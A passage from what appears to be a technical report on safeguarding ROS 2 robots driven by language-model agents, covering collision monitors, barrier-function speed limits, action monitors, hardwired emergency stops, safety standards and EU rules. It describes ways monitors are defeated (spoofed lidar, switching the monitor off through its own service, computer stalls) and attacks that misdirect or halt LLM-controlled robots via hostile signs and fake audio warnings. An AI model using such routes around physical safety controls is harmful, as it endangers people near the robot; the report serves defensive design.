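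Clamping can push a robot off its planned path if it steers by turning its left and right wheels at different speeds. Suppose the example robot's left wheel should turn at 20 radians per second and its right at 30, which produces a curve with a radius of 1 m. If the limiter reduces only the right wheel, to 25, the robot slows down and the radius grows to 1.8 m. This wider turn may matter in a narrow corridor.

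Owners can't assume the limits are on. ros2_control's *Controller Manager* documentation lists the default for enforce_command_limits as false in the older Jazzy release and true in the development version. Even with the setting on, the robot description can switch off the limits for a single joint, according to ros2_control's page on joint limiting. At startup, the software prints the limits it found for each joint. In the page's example, the acceleration limit is "nan", meaning there isn't one.

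### The Nav2 Collision Monitor

Joint limits don't account for obstacles. Nav2's Collision Monitor node handles these by receiving velocity commands on one topic and passing them on, reduced if necessary, to /cmd_vel. It reads the laser scanner or depth camera directly and doesn't use Nav2's obstacle map or planners, so a mistake in the planned route doesn't affect it.

The owner draws zones around the robot. Nav2's *Collision Monitor Node* describes four types, each of which responds by default to at least four sensor readings:

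| Zone | What happens when there is an obstacle | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The robot stops until the obstacle is gone | None needed |
| Slowdown | The speed is multiplied by a ratio | 0.5 |
| Limit | Forward and turning speeds have a maximum | 0.5 m/s and 0.5 radians per second |
| Approach | The robot slows to stay a set time away from a collision | 2 seconds |

If several zones apply, the monitor uses the strictest one. Nav2's *Collision Monitor* reports that the calculation takes about 4 to 5 milliseconds for a laser scan with 360 readings and up to about 21 milliseconds for a depth image with 24,000 points. At 1 m/s, the robot moves about 5 mm in the first case and 2 cm in the second, so zone size matters far more than computing time.

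Nav2's tutorial *Using Collision Monitor* sets a slowdown zone that reaches 0.6 m ahead of the centre of the robot's base and a stop zone that reaches 0.4 m. These zones would be fine for a TurtleBot3, but the example robot, moving at 1 m/s, would hit an obstacle. If its front bumper is 0.2 m ahead of the centre, the bumper is 0.4 m from an obstacle that has just entered the slowdown zone. The robot travels 0.1 m before it starts braking, so it has 0.3 m left to brake and hits the obstacle at about 0.63 m/s.

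The tutorial's zones also start at the robot's centre and extend forwards, so they don't cover the floor behind it and would not stop the slow reverse movement that passed the simple gate earlier. Nav2 can solve both problems if someone configures it to use a different zone for each range of velocities, including reverse.

Small objects can also fall below the threshold of four readings. A scanner that takes 360 readings, one per degree, spaces them about 1 cm apart at 0.6 m, so a chair leg less than 3 cm wide returns fewer than four. With a depth camera, the default settings exclude everything lower than 5 cm or higher than 50 cm, including the edge of a table.

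By default, the Collision Monitor stops the robot if a sensor sends no new data for two seconds, during which a robot moving at 1 m/s travels two metres. Nav2's example configuration shortens this timeout to 0.2 seconds for the laser scanner but lengthens it to five seconds for the depth camera. Setting the timeout to zero disables the check.

An attacker could use the monitor's own controls to bypass it without fooling the sensors. A service can turn the whole monitor on or off, and a zone can take its shape from a topic. The SROS2 permissions described earlier should prevent the language-model agent from calling that service or publishing to that topic.

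### A speed limit that depends on distance

A stop zone has a hard edge. The robot drives at full speed until an obstacle crosses the edge, and then brakes as hard as it can. A control barrier function, a tool from control theory, produces a smoother limit. The designer chooses a quantity h that is positive while the robot is safe, and the monitor allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

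Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that the designer sets. When h is large, it is allowed to shrink quickly, but the limit tightens as h approaches zero, and at zero h is not allowed to shrink at all.

For a robot driving straight at a stationary obstacle, a natural choice is h = d − d_min, the distance to the obstacle minus the smallest distance allowed. The distance shrinks at the robot's speed, so dh/dt = −v and the condition becomes

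v ≤ α(d − d_min)

With α = 1 per second, d_min = 0.35 m and an obstacle one metre away, the limit is

v ≤ 1 × (1.00 − 0.35) = 0.65 m/s

If an agent requests 0.5 m/s, the monitor allows it until the robot gets close enough to an obstacle that the speed limit falls below that. At 0.6 m from the obstacle, the limit is 0.25 m/s, and the monitor lowers the command to match. At 0.35 m, the limit is zero, so the robot must stop. If someone steps in at 0.25 m, the limit becomes −0.1 m/s, and the robot has to back away.

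The Collision Monitor's approach zone works in nearly the same way. To stay at least two seconds from a collision, a robot driving straight toward an obstacle must limit its speed to half the remaining distance per second. This is the barrier condition with α = 0.5 and d_min = 0.

A larger α lets the robot keep its speed for longer, but then it has to brake harder. A robot that follows the limit exactly decelerates at α × v. At 1 m/s, α = 1 requires 1 m/s², the most our example robot can manage, and α = 2 would require 2 m/s². The calculation also assumes that the robot reaches each commanded speed instantly. A real robot reacts late, so the designer has to choose a smaller α or a larger d_min. If the obstacle is a person walking towards the robot at 0.5 m/s, the limit must also drop by 0.5 m/s, which leaves 0.15 m/s at a distance of one metre.

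### Cancelling an action goal

Lowering a velocity makes sense when the problem is speed or distance, but some actions are wrong for the task at any speed. For example, a robot carrying a box across a room shouldn't open its gripper on the way. Nav2 controls only the driving, MoveIt 2, the usual software for planning arm movements, controls only the arm, and neither tracks what the other is doing.

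*ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) extends an existing monitoring tool, ROSMonitoring, to ROS 2 actions. The developer names an action, such as navigate_to_pose, in a configuration file, and the tool generates a program that sits between the action's client and its server. ROS 2 builds every action from three services and two topics. The generated program matches their messages by the goal's identifier to track which goals are still running.

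The rules are in a separate program, called the oracle, which gives a verdict on each event. It can use any formal language that fits the task. Paltrinieri and Ferrando used temporal logic, as RoboGuard does:

```
G( nav_request          → arm_stowed or arm_carry )
G( arm_request          → not navigation_active )
G( gripper_open_request → not navigation_active )
```

The first rule allows the robot to start driving only if its arm is folded or in a safe carrying position. The others forbid it from moving the arm or opening the gripper while it is driving.

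Cancelling takes some care, because just dropping a message can make things worse. If the monitor hides a goal's progress reports, the client stops receiving them but the robot keeps moving. What the monitor does depends on how far the goal has got:

| When the rule is broken | What ROSMonitoring does |
|---|---|
| The client requests the goal | Rejects it, so the server never receives it |
| The server has just accepted it | Asks the server to cancel and tells the client that the goal was rejected |
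| The goal is running | Tries to cancel it and withholds the progress message |
| The result arrives | Reports the goal as aborted, although the robot may already have done the job |

The researchers tried this in simulation on a Husky wheeled base with a Kinova arm. In one scenario, the robot was carrying a box on a five-metre trip and, after two metres, received a request to open its gripper. It dropped the box when there was no monitor, but with the monitor it kept the gripper closed and drove on to its destination. In the other scenario, the monitor rejected an arm movement during a trip and allowed it afterwards.

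In both of these tests, the monitor rejected a new goal before it started, so they reveal less about stopping a moving robot than the tool's design suggests. Paltrinieri and Ferrando leave tests of cancellation, simultaneous goals and server failures to future work. A ROS 2 action server can refuse a cancellation request, and even if it accepts, the robot needs time to brake. Cancellation also can't stop a program that publishes directly to /cmd_vel, because there is no goal to cancel.

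The overhead measurements used an action that computes Fibonacci numbers, because it finishes almost immediately. Across 7,600 combinations of settings, monitored runs took a median of 6.5 times as long as unmonitored ones. In the largest test, 400 goals took 8.8 seconds with monitoring and 0.9 seconds without it.

That ratio is high mostly because the goals were so short. Monitoring added a median of 5 milliseconds per goal for the shortest sequences and 17 milliseconds for the longest, which nobody would notice on a ten-second trip. A real trip would probably involve more progress messages, though, and each one has to wait for a verdict. The oracle in the benchmark approved everything without evaluating any rules, so real rules would take longer. All the messages for one monitor also share a single connection, so a slow verdict can delay the next. This monitor is therefore better suited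 to supervising tasks than to emergency braking.

### Handing control to a trusted program

Some robots can't just stop. A drone that cuts its motors falls, so its monitor needs another way to keep it safe. The Simplex architecture provides one by giving the robot an advanced controller that performs well but that nobody has proved safe, and a safe controller that is slower or clumsier but simple enough to verify. A decision module checks the robot's state at regular intervals and switches to the safe controller when the robot could otherwise break the safety rule before the next check.

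On a wheeled robot, the safe controller might only brake. Suppose the decision module checks every 0.1 seconds, the robot drives at 1 m/s, and it brakes at 1 m/s². Before the next check it can travel 0.1 m, and it then needs 0.5 m to stop. The module therefore has to switch to the safe controller as soon as it measures less than 0.6 m to the obstacle. This 0.6 m is the stopping distance again, with the checking interval as the reaction time.

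The untrusted controller can be anything, including one that takes instructions from a language model. The safety argument doesn't depend on what text the model has read or who wrote that text, provided that the switch works and the model can't send commands to the motors another way.

If the advanced controller regained control at 0.6 m from the obstacle, it might accelerate straight at it, and the two controllers would alternate. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) added a second, stricter condition for switching back. The safe controller must first bring the robot well inside the safe region, say 1 m from the obstacle. Developers declare the two controllers and the conditions in SOTER's own programming language, and its compiler generates the decision module and checks that the parts meet the requirements of the safety proof.

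Desai and colleagues used a surveillance drone to show why this is useful. A standard autopilot's speed-optimised controller overshot the corners of its route and entered areas with obstacles. A controller trained by machine learning mostly followed a figure of eight but occasionally strayed dangerously far from it. SOTER kept both simulated and real drones safe despite untrusted controllers and deliberately inserted bugs. Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues later brought the system to ROS (*SOTER on ROS*, 2020) and tested it in simulation on several robots patrolling together.

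Neither paper used a language model or a deliberate attacker. The drone study assumed fixed obstacles known in advance, no wind, and an estimate of the drone's own position that was accurate within known bounds. An attacker who can falsify that estimate breaks the last assumption, so the proof no longer applies.

ros2_control has a feature that looks similar. A developer can list fallback controllers, which start when the active controller reports an error. But a controller that drives the robot towards a person at full speed is working correctly as far as the software can tell, so it reports no error and the fallback never starts.

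### Safe-ROS and what its proof covers

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) put a formally verified monitor on a real robot, a four-wheeled Scout Mini that could inspect nuclear waste stores. The robot ran ROS 1, but the design would also work in ROS 2.

A small rule-based program called the agent, which uses no language model, monitors the laser scan. Its only rule is to stop when an obstacle is within 5 cm. A second program, the interceptor, normally forwards the navigation software's commands on the velocity topic, but sends zero velocities when the agent signals a stop.

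The researchers verified both parts. For the agent, they used a model checker, which explores every possible run of a program, to prove

```
G( too_close → F stopped )
```

F means "eventually", so the formula says that whenever the agent believes the robot is too close to something, it will at some point believe the robot has stopped. The formula sets no deadline, because the model checker couldn't express one, so a stop ten seconds later would satisfy it. It also concerns the agent's beliefs, so the proof would still hold if the robot slid into a wall after the agent sent its signal. The proof for the interceptor shows that a stop request always replaces the velocity with zeros, but it uses a model of the program instead of the Python code itself.

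In laboratory tests, the robot stopped every time the researchers moved cones and barrels into its path, but they don't report how many times they tried. In simulation, the navigation software steered the robot too close to obstacles so often that they had to adjust its settings, which suggests that the monitor was needed.

The 5 cm threshold is enough only for a very slow robot, up to about 0.23 m/s with the reaction time and braking given earlier. The published code compares 5 cm with the scanner's smallest distance reading, so the space left in front of the bumper depends on where the scanner is mounted.

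A bigger weakness is that the robot can keep driving if the agent crashes, because the interceptor lets commands through unless it receives a stop signal. The earlier SROS2 example avoids this because every velocity command has to pass through its safety monitor. If the monitor crashes, no commands reach the base controller and the timeout stops the robot. Safe-ROS could get the same protection if the agent sent a regular "all clear" signal and the interceptor stopped the robot when that signal was missing.

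### What defeats a monitor

False sensor data is the most direct way to defeat a monitor. False laser scans like those in *RIPA* could mislead a Collision Monitor as well as a language model. If the scans showed free space in every direction, the monitor would find nothing in its zones, and the barrier condition would allow full speed. The sensor timeout wouldn't help, because the false data would keep arriving. SROS2 permissions stop unauthorized nodes from publishing to the scan topic, and a second sensor of a different kind makes the attack harder because the attacker must falsify both.

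A monitor also misses any hazard that its rules don't describe. The Collision Monitor reacts to objects in its zones, but a horizontal laser scan doesn't show the missing floor at the top of a staircase. The monitor also can't detect the restricted room or the medicine in the bin as hazards, since the robot can reach both without coming near anything. SafeGate's contracts, which also run during motion, can cover some of these cases if a person or program has written the right condition.

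The third problem is that the monitor's computer can stall. In Safe-ROS, the monitor and the navigation software shared a computer and a laser scanner to save resources, though Benjumea and colleagues say that a finished system should separate the two. In ros2_control, the joint limits and the base controller share a loop that runs 100 times a second by default, so everything in it has to finish within 10 milliseconds. ROS's *Running Controllers Asynchronously* describes a controller that needs 15 milliseconds, which slows the whole loop unless the developer moves it to a separate thread. When the loop runs late, the software prints a warning and keeps running.

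A language model running on the robot's own computer could cause this kind of delay without any attack, because it competes with the monitor for the processor and memory. Linux can give the monitor priority, but the Collision Monitor's setting for this is off by default.

If the monitor stalls but the rest of the computer keeps running, the base controller's timeout still stops the robot. A robot moving at 1 m/s travels about a metre before it stops. If the whole computer freezes, the timeout stops working too, and the motor driver may hold the last speed it received unless it has its own timeout or safety-rated hardware cuts the power.

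## Which protections must work without ROS 2?

When a robot's main computer freezes or an attacker takes it over, only protections that don't need that computer can still stop the robot.

### Why a stop message is not an emergency stop

A stop button on a web page is easy to build and convenient for pausing a robot that is working properly, but it is unreliable in an emergency. Pressing it publishes a message on a ROS 2 topic, and a node on the robot responds by sending zero velocities. This requires the network, the robot's computer and several programs to work, and a fault in any of them may have caused the emergency.

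If a failed planner keeps publishing 0.5 m/s ten times a second and the stop node sends a single zero velocity to the same topic, the next bad command replaces it within a tenth of a second. If the Wi-Fi drops, the stop message never arrives, and the web page that sent it can't detect the loss because a publisher gets no reply. An attacker who controls the computer can shut down the stop node. In Darknavy's demonstration, the hijacked Unitree humanoid no longer responded to its own controller.

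A stop that bypasses the language-model agent, like ROSClaw's, helps if the agent misbehaves. But any stop sent as a ROS 2 message won't work if ROS 2 fails.

The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) requires the emergency stop to be available and operational at all times. The stop must last until someone deliberately resets the device, and the reset may allow a restart but must not trigger one. Publishing a single zero-velocity command to a ROS 2 topic meets neither condition. Software should also cancel any unfinished navigation goal during the stop, or the robot may drive off as soon as its motors regain power.

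### From the button to the brake

A hardwired emergency stop works through a chain that contains no ROS 2 messages:

1. The button opens two electrical contacts, each on its own wire. Current normally flows through both, so a cut wire has the same effect as pressing the button.
2. The safety controller, a small computer or relay built for this job, detects the loss of current and switches off its outputs to the motor drive.
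3. The motor drive has a function called safe torque off, which blocks the electrical pulses that turn the motor. The drive may still receive a command for 1 m/s, but the motor can't produce any torque.
4. A spring presses the brake on. In normal operation an electric current holds the brake off, so it also engages when the power fails.

A safety laser scanner can start the same chain. When its own electronics detect an object inside a programmed zone, they switch off two outputs wired to the safety controller. The false laser readings in *RIPA* went out on a ROS 2 topic, so they could not have changed these outputs. Holding a board in front of the scanner would only make the robot stop.

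This protection is weaker if ROS 2 chooses the zone. A robot needs a long zone at 1 m/s and a short one to move slowly through a doorway, and a scanner can store both. If the navigation computer selects the zone, an attacker who controls that computer can drive the robot fast with the short zone active. The safety controller should choose the zone instead, using speed sensors wired directly to it.

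The button has two contacts because one can fail. If one contact welds shut, pressing the button still opens the other, and the robot stops. The controller detects that only one of the two signals changed and prevents a restart until someone repairs the button. Without this check, the first fault could go unnoticed for years, and a second would then disable the button. Many controllers also send short test pulses down the wires to find short circuits, and read a signal back from the drive to confirm that it switched off.

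The door switch on a robot cell can use the same kind of circuit.

### Three kinds of stop

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

| Category | What happens | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power immediately | Emergency stop on a machine that stops quickly by itself |
| 1 | The motors brake the machine, then lose power | Emergency stop on a machine that would otherwise coast |
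| 2 | The motors brake the machine and keep their power | A pause in which an arm holds its position |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. The EU regulation requires the machine to monitor and maintain the stopped condition if a stop leaves the motors powered.

Category 0 sounds safest, but some robots travel further with it. The example robot brakes at 1 m/s² under motor control, so it needs 0.5 m to stop from 1 m/s. If it had no mechanical brake and coasted to a halt at 0.2 m/s² (an illustrative value), it would need

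1² / (2 × 0.2) = 2.5 m

A Category 1 stop would be better for this robot. The safety controller would still have to cut the torque after a fixed delay, in case the controlled braking failed.

### How reliable the chain has to be

The usual standard for such circuits is ISO 13849-1. It begins by asking the designer to define each safety function in detail. DGUV's *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's accident insurers, lists some of the required items. For the example robot, they might be:

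| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Title | Stop for a person in the robot's path |
| Triggering event | The safety scanner detects an object in its zone while the robot is moving |
| Reaction | Brake, then remove the motor torque |
| Safe state | Standing still with no torque and the brake on |
| Required performance level | c or d, depending on where the robot works |

Performance levels run from a to e, with e the most reliable. To find the required level, the designer assumes that the safety function has already failed. IDEC, which makes safety switches, gives the example of someone opening a guard door and the hazard behind it not stopping. The equivalent failure on our robot would be the scanner detecting a person but the robot continuing to drive.

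The designer then answers three questions. Suppose the robot weighs 100 kg and works in a storeroom that people seldom enter:

- How severe could the injury be? A robot of this weight could break someone's leg, so the answer is serious (S2).
- How often are people exposed? They seldom enter the room, so the answer is seldom (F1).
- Could a person avoid the harm? The robot is slow enough for most people to step aside, so the answer is possible (P1).

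According to the sensor manufacturer Keyence, the required level for S2, F1 and P1 is c. If the owner moves the same robot to a busy hospital corridor, exposure becomes frequent (F2) and the required level rises to d.

Level d means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. A robot that runs 2,000 hours a year would have less than a 0.2% chance of such a failure each year. The designer must show that the finished circuit reaches the required level, using the failure rates of its parts, the share of faults its diagnostics detect, and the chance that one cause disables both channels. Level e requires more than one channel, according to boxic24's *Performance level safety calculation*, a page from a company that sells safety sensors.

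These calculations cover faults, not attacks. A scanner can meet level d and still have its factory password, which might let an attacker shrink its zone. The open-source release of ROS 2 has no certified performance level, so a designer can't count an ordinary ROS 2 monitor towards the total.

### What the robot standards cover

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. The new edition also adds rules for robots that share a workspace with people, and cybersecurity requirements, but only as far as they affect the robot's safety. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary from the American standards institute ANSI, does not list learned components among the main changes. This omission matters less because a well-designed safety function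 limits the robot whether its commands come from a language model or a joystick.

The standard's scope is a bigger problem for the robots in this report, because ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes healthcare robots, consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. This leaves out the household robot and the hospital delivery robot from earlier sections. The standard also treats the robot as an incomplete machine, so whoever installs it has to assess the finished system, including the tool, the load and the surroundings. A wheeled robot that moves goods in a warehouse usually comes under a separate standard, ISO 3691-4.

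SafeGate takes some of its hazard templates from ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots such as mobile servants. The 2014 edition lists incorrect autonomous decisions as a hazard that the designer must deal with, a description that fits a language model well. It has no specific requirements for cybersecurity or language models.

For robots that may touch people, ISO/TS 15066 gives limits on force and pressure for different parts of the body. The limit for the chest is 140 newtons if the robot presses someone against a wall, and twice that for a brief bump. To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the designer treats the body as a spring with stiffness k:

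v = F / √(μk)  with  1/μ = 1/m_person + 1/m_robot

The specification gives the chest a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 40 kg. For an arm with an effective mass of 12 kg, μ is 9.2 kg, and the highest speed for a brief bump is

280 / √(9.2 × 25,000) ≈ 0.58 m/s

If the arm picks up something heavy and its effective mass rises to 22 kg, the speed limit falls to 0.47 m/s. The designer therefore has to calculate the limit for the heaviest load the arm can carry, because a language model may command it to pick up anything within reach.

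The limits also assume blunt contact. A knife can cut someone with far less force, so these limits would not have made the MuTRAP robot safe near a real hand.

### When the EU rules apply

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | Since 11 September 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, most other duties | From 11 December 2027 |
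| AI requirements for machinery | By 2 August 2028 |

EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, confirms the date when the Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive. Some pages still give the original date of 14 January, which the EU later corrected, as a comparison by the compliance consultancy IBF Solutions shows.

The Machinery Regulation's annex of safety requirements covers accidental and deliberate tampering with software, data or hardware, which it calls corruption. Manufacturers must identify and protect safety-critical software and data. Connecting another device must not lead to a hazardous situation, and the machine must record any interference with its software or configuration. Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" where appropriate to the risk.

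The regulation forbids uncontrolled changes to parameters that could cause a hazard, which could include the altered wheel radius described earlier. The manufacturer's risk assessment sets the limits of safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operator may change them in a way that creates danger. An agent should therefore have no way to reduce the distance at which a safety monitor reacts. It is less certain whether a hostile sign counts as a reasonably foreseeable attack, though published experiments make it harder for a manufacturer to claim that it could not have foreseen one. IBF Solutions describes EN 50742 as the first standard on how to meet the regulation's requirements for protection against corruption.

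The regulation can also apply to a company that connects a language model to a robot it bought. This change may count as a substantial modification if the manufacturer didn't foresee it and it creates a hazard that needs significant new protective measures. If it does count, the company has to repeat the safety assessment.

The Cyber Resilience Act is broader. It covers most products that connect to a device or network, and it does not single out safety functions. Products must protect data, commands, programs and configuration from unauthorised changes, and report corruption. They must also have a secure default configuration, so the manufacturer of a ROS 2 robot may find it hard to justify leaving SROS2 off. Most of these duties start on 11 December 2027, according to *Cyber Resilience Act*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

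Manufacturers already have to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe incidents (NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*). This duty covers products sold before the act applied, even if the manufacturer no longer supports them (Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*). If someone used the Bluetooth flaw to attack Unitree robots sold in the EU, Unitree would have to report it once it learned of the attack. A flaw that researchers have published but nobody has exploited doesn't trigger this duty.

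The rules for learned safety components are less settled. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, removed machinery from the part of the AI Act whose high-risk requirements apply directly. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2028. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* describes this as a way to keep manufacturers from having to do two separate assessments.

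Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that workers lose protection in the meantime. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person, never triggers the emergency brake, and leaves no record of why. The article argues that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific duties. That is largely right about matters such as training data, but the regulation does have rules for learning systems. Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must stay within their defined task and movement space, and those with software-based safety systems must be able to record safety decisions and keep the data for a year. It is unclear whether this wording covers a language model that doesn't change after installation.

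Under the 2026 regulation, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A learned person detector that triggers the brakes would qualify, but an agent that only turns requests into destinations probably wouldn't, even though it can send the robot somewhere dangerous.

### A language model that reads the safety standard

A language model can help design a safety system without controlling it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, had a model turn ISO 13849 into a rule that ordinary software can check. (They are a different group from the one behind *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*.) The model works only at the design stage, so nobody can reach it with a prompt while the robot is running. The resulting rule is

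distance ≥ v_max × T_stop + d_offset

Here v_max is the highest speed at which the person and the robot can approach each other, and T_stop is the time from camera image to stop signal. The offset is 1.5 times the robot's braking distance.

Two identical low-cost computers analyse camera images independently and look for people in a danger zone. Each monitors the other through a regular signal and by measuring its voltages. The design aims for performance level d and for Category 3 in ISO 13849, which means that no single fault may disable the safety function. (These categories are unrelated to the stop categories above.)

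The researchers measured the delay over 10,000 cycles in three scenes. It averaged 35 to 40 milliseconds and never exceeded 58. They also introduced four kinds of fault:

| Fault | Time to detect | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen AI processor | 2 ms | 0.3 s |
| Drop in supply voltage | 38 ms | 40 s |
| Lost signal from the other computer | 52 ms | 40 s |
| Sensor fault | 2.0 s | 1.2 s |

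The second computer keeps working while the first one restarts. Detecting the sensor fault takes two seconds, a threshold chosen to avoid false alarms. That delay is safe only if the other computer still has a working view.

Nothing was certified, and Huang and colleagues don't claim otherwise. At 35 milliseconds each, 10,000 cycles take about six minutes, which is too short to demonstrate a failure rate below one in a million hours. They also don't report how often the detector misses a person. Two computers running the same detector would probably miss the same person, so the second computer protects against a broken board much better than against a confusing image.

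The paper doesn't test whether the language model interpreted the standard correctly, and the rule shows why an engineer should check it. Suppose a person walks at 1.5 m/s towards the example robot, which is moving at 1 m/s and needs 0.5 m to brake. With the longest measured delay, the rule asks for

2.5 × 0.058 + 1.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.9 m

But the robot takes a second to brake, and the person walks another 1.5 m in that time, so the robot and the person need to be about 2.1 m apart when the person comes into view. The shortfall would be smaller for a robot arm that brakes faster, but the rule still leaves out the distance the person moves during braking, whatever the machine.

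### Where should the motor limits go?

The safety chain can stop a robot, but the robot also needs a limit on how fast its motors turn while it works. The developer who started the *Proposal* thread asks other ROS users to choose the least bad of three places for this limit: in ros2_control or the motor driver, in a wrapper node around the controllers, or in a separate device on the bus (the cable that carries commands to the motors). The developer is building a prototype of this device and asks anyone who prefers another place to explain why.

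The thread doesn't settle the matter. Its one substantive reply doesn't pick a place and instead asks how each part behaves when it fails, and whether a limit that holds at 10 commands a second still holds at 200. The choice becomes clearer if we compare what each place can stop:

| What happens | ros2_control or driver | Wrapper node | Device on the motor bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent requests 5 m/s through the usual topic | Limits it | Limits it | Limits it |
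| A program sends commands directly to the controller inside the wrapper | Limits it | Misses it | Limits it |
| A program sends commands to the motor without using the driver | Misses it | Misses it | Limits it, if the command passes through the device |
| An attacker controls the robot's computer | The attacker can remove the limit | The attacker can remove the limit | Limits it, if the computer can't reprogram the device |

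The device on the bus stops the most, but it must decode each motor manufacturer's commands, and it adds another part that can fail. It also can't easily detect whether the robot is in an empty hall or a crowded ward, so its speed limit has to allow the fastest work the robot does. Software in ROS 2 can use the map to set a lower limit in the ward.

It makes sense to set limits both outside and inside ROS 2. The absolute maximum speed belongs on the bus or in the motor drive, because it has to hold even when the computer fails or an attacker controls it. Some drives already offer a certified speed limit, which is a safer choice than a prototype. Lower limits for particular rooms and tasks can stay in ROS 2, where developers can change them easily. A wrapper node can catch mistakes, but it is the easiest of the three to bypass.

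### What the hardware cannot judge

Working hardware protections wouldn't stop the hospital robot from following the printed notice to Station 103 instead of Station 101. The safety scanner would detect no obstacles in the corridor, the motor drive would measure a normal speed, and nobody would press the emergency stop button. A force limit wouldn't stop a household robot from putting medicine in the bin either, because that takes no more force than throwing away an empty carton.

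Huang and colleagues call ordinary safety sensors "semantically blind" because they can't distinguish a trained operator from an intruder. To try to address this, they tested learned detectors for unusual objects and unusual behaviour. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detectors averaged 0.68 for objects and 0.75 for behaviour, and scored 0.45 on one set of objects. They ran on a workstation and are not yet good enough to decide when a robot should stop.

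When hardware can't check whether a delivery is correct, it can sometimes check a related condition. A locked compartment on the hospital robot could open only for a badge from Station 101, so a nurse at Station 103 couldn't take the package by mistake. But the lock only compares the badge with a list, so if someone has entered the wrong patient's medicine for Station 101, a nurse there will still be able to open the compartment and take it.

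## When does stopping the robot cause harm?

Nearly all the protections described so far work by stopping the robot. Stopping is usually right for a wheeled robot in an empty corridor, but a humanoid that stops mid-stride can fall on someone. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) argues that after a fault, a robot should reach a state whose remaining risk is acceptable, and that switching off the motors may not be enough.

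In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), the safe state is standing balanced and upright, which needs power. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes a controller that estimates whether the robot can still stop upright from its current position. If the robot can't, the controller damps the joints as it falls.

### Four robots that need a better safe state

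A drone in flight falls if its motors stop. PX4 is an open-source autopilot that accepts commands from ROS 2. According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, most of its failsafes put the drone in Hold mode for a set time before it lands or returns. In Hold mode, a multicopter hovers and a fixed-wing aircraft circles, according to an older copy of the guide, *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*.

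A drone can hover only while its battery lasts. If it has four minutes of charge left and needs three to fly home, it can wait for one minute at most. The flight controller therefore has to track the charge needed for the return. It also has to hold the drone's position without help from the language model or the ROS 2 computer.

*Physical AI* (2026) warns that cutting power to an arm holding a heavy box over a person could make it drop the box. It would be safer to hold the box still, move it slowly away from the person and set it down. *ARC-2* (2026) proposes a similar sequence, in which the robot slows, brings its current action to a safe intermediate point and asks an operator to take over. *ARC-2* reserves the immediate emergency stop for the most serious violations.

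For this, the controller needs to know where the person is and where it can put the box. The arm also needs joint brakes and a gripper that stays closed without power, in case an emergency stop happens before the box is down. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to prevent dangerous drift after a stop. It also lets some circuits stay connected to hold parts when someone isolates the machine from its power supply.

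**A robot stopped in front of an emergency exit** can trap people. MiR's *In case of fire* recommends planning so that robots don't stop in front of exits, fire extinguishers or first-aid equipment. The *RMF Systems Engineering Handbook* includes a test for a robot deployment at a library in Singapore, in which the robot parks in a designated spot during a fire alarm.

A robot 0.8 m long driving past a doorway 1 m wide blocks at least part of it for 1.8 m of travel, and at 0.25 m/s it can clear the doorway in about seven seconds. The controller needs a map of places where the robot must not stop, and a monitor that still allows slow movement when the way is clear. If the motors have failed, staff need a way to release the brakes and push the robot.

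Stopped vehicles have already caused this kind of problem on roads. In Austin, a Waymo robotaxi briefly blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting, according to The Daily Dot's *Next level dystopian*. A police officer spoke to the company through the car's speakers and got the car moved. Geo News' *Robot refuses to leave active SWAT scene in Arizona* (2026) reports that a DoorDash delivery robot drove into a police operation in June 2026 and stopped there until a technician removed it. DoorDash said the robot had "stopped and waited safely". Neither report mentions an attack or a language model.

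**A delivery robot carrying urgent medicine** can stop in a corridor without hurting anyone nearby, but the patient goes without treatment. Its safe state should therefore include a call for help. Suppose the hospital robot from earlier must deliver its package by 14:30. If a nurse needs five minutes to reach the robot and four to carry the package to Station 101, the robot must raise the alarm by 14:21. To do this, the robot needs the deadline stored in its controller, a working connection to the staff, and a compartment that an authorised nurse can open.

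Another robot may not be able to take over a stopped robot's task automatically. Open-RMF, software that coordinates robots from different manufacturers, can reassign a broken robot's waiting tasks to other robots but not the task in progress, according to aaronchongth's forum answer, *Handling Robot Breakdowns in Open RMF* (2025).

### Stopping robots with false warnings

An attacker can exploit a robot that stops too readily. False lidar readings halted the robot in *RIPA*, but that attack required access to the ROS 2 network. Steinberg and Gal needed only a few words in the robot's audio for what they call a semantic denial-of-service attack. The words sound like an ordinary safety warning, so the model stops as a precaution.

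Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B each controlled a simulated home robot in the tests. Each model received a task, a generated picture of a room and a transcript of the audio, and chose one of 25 functions.

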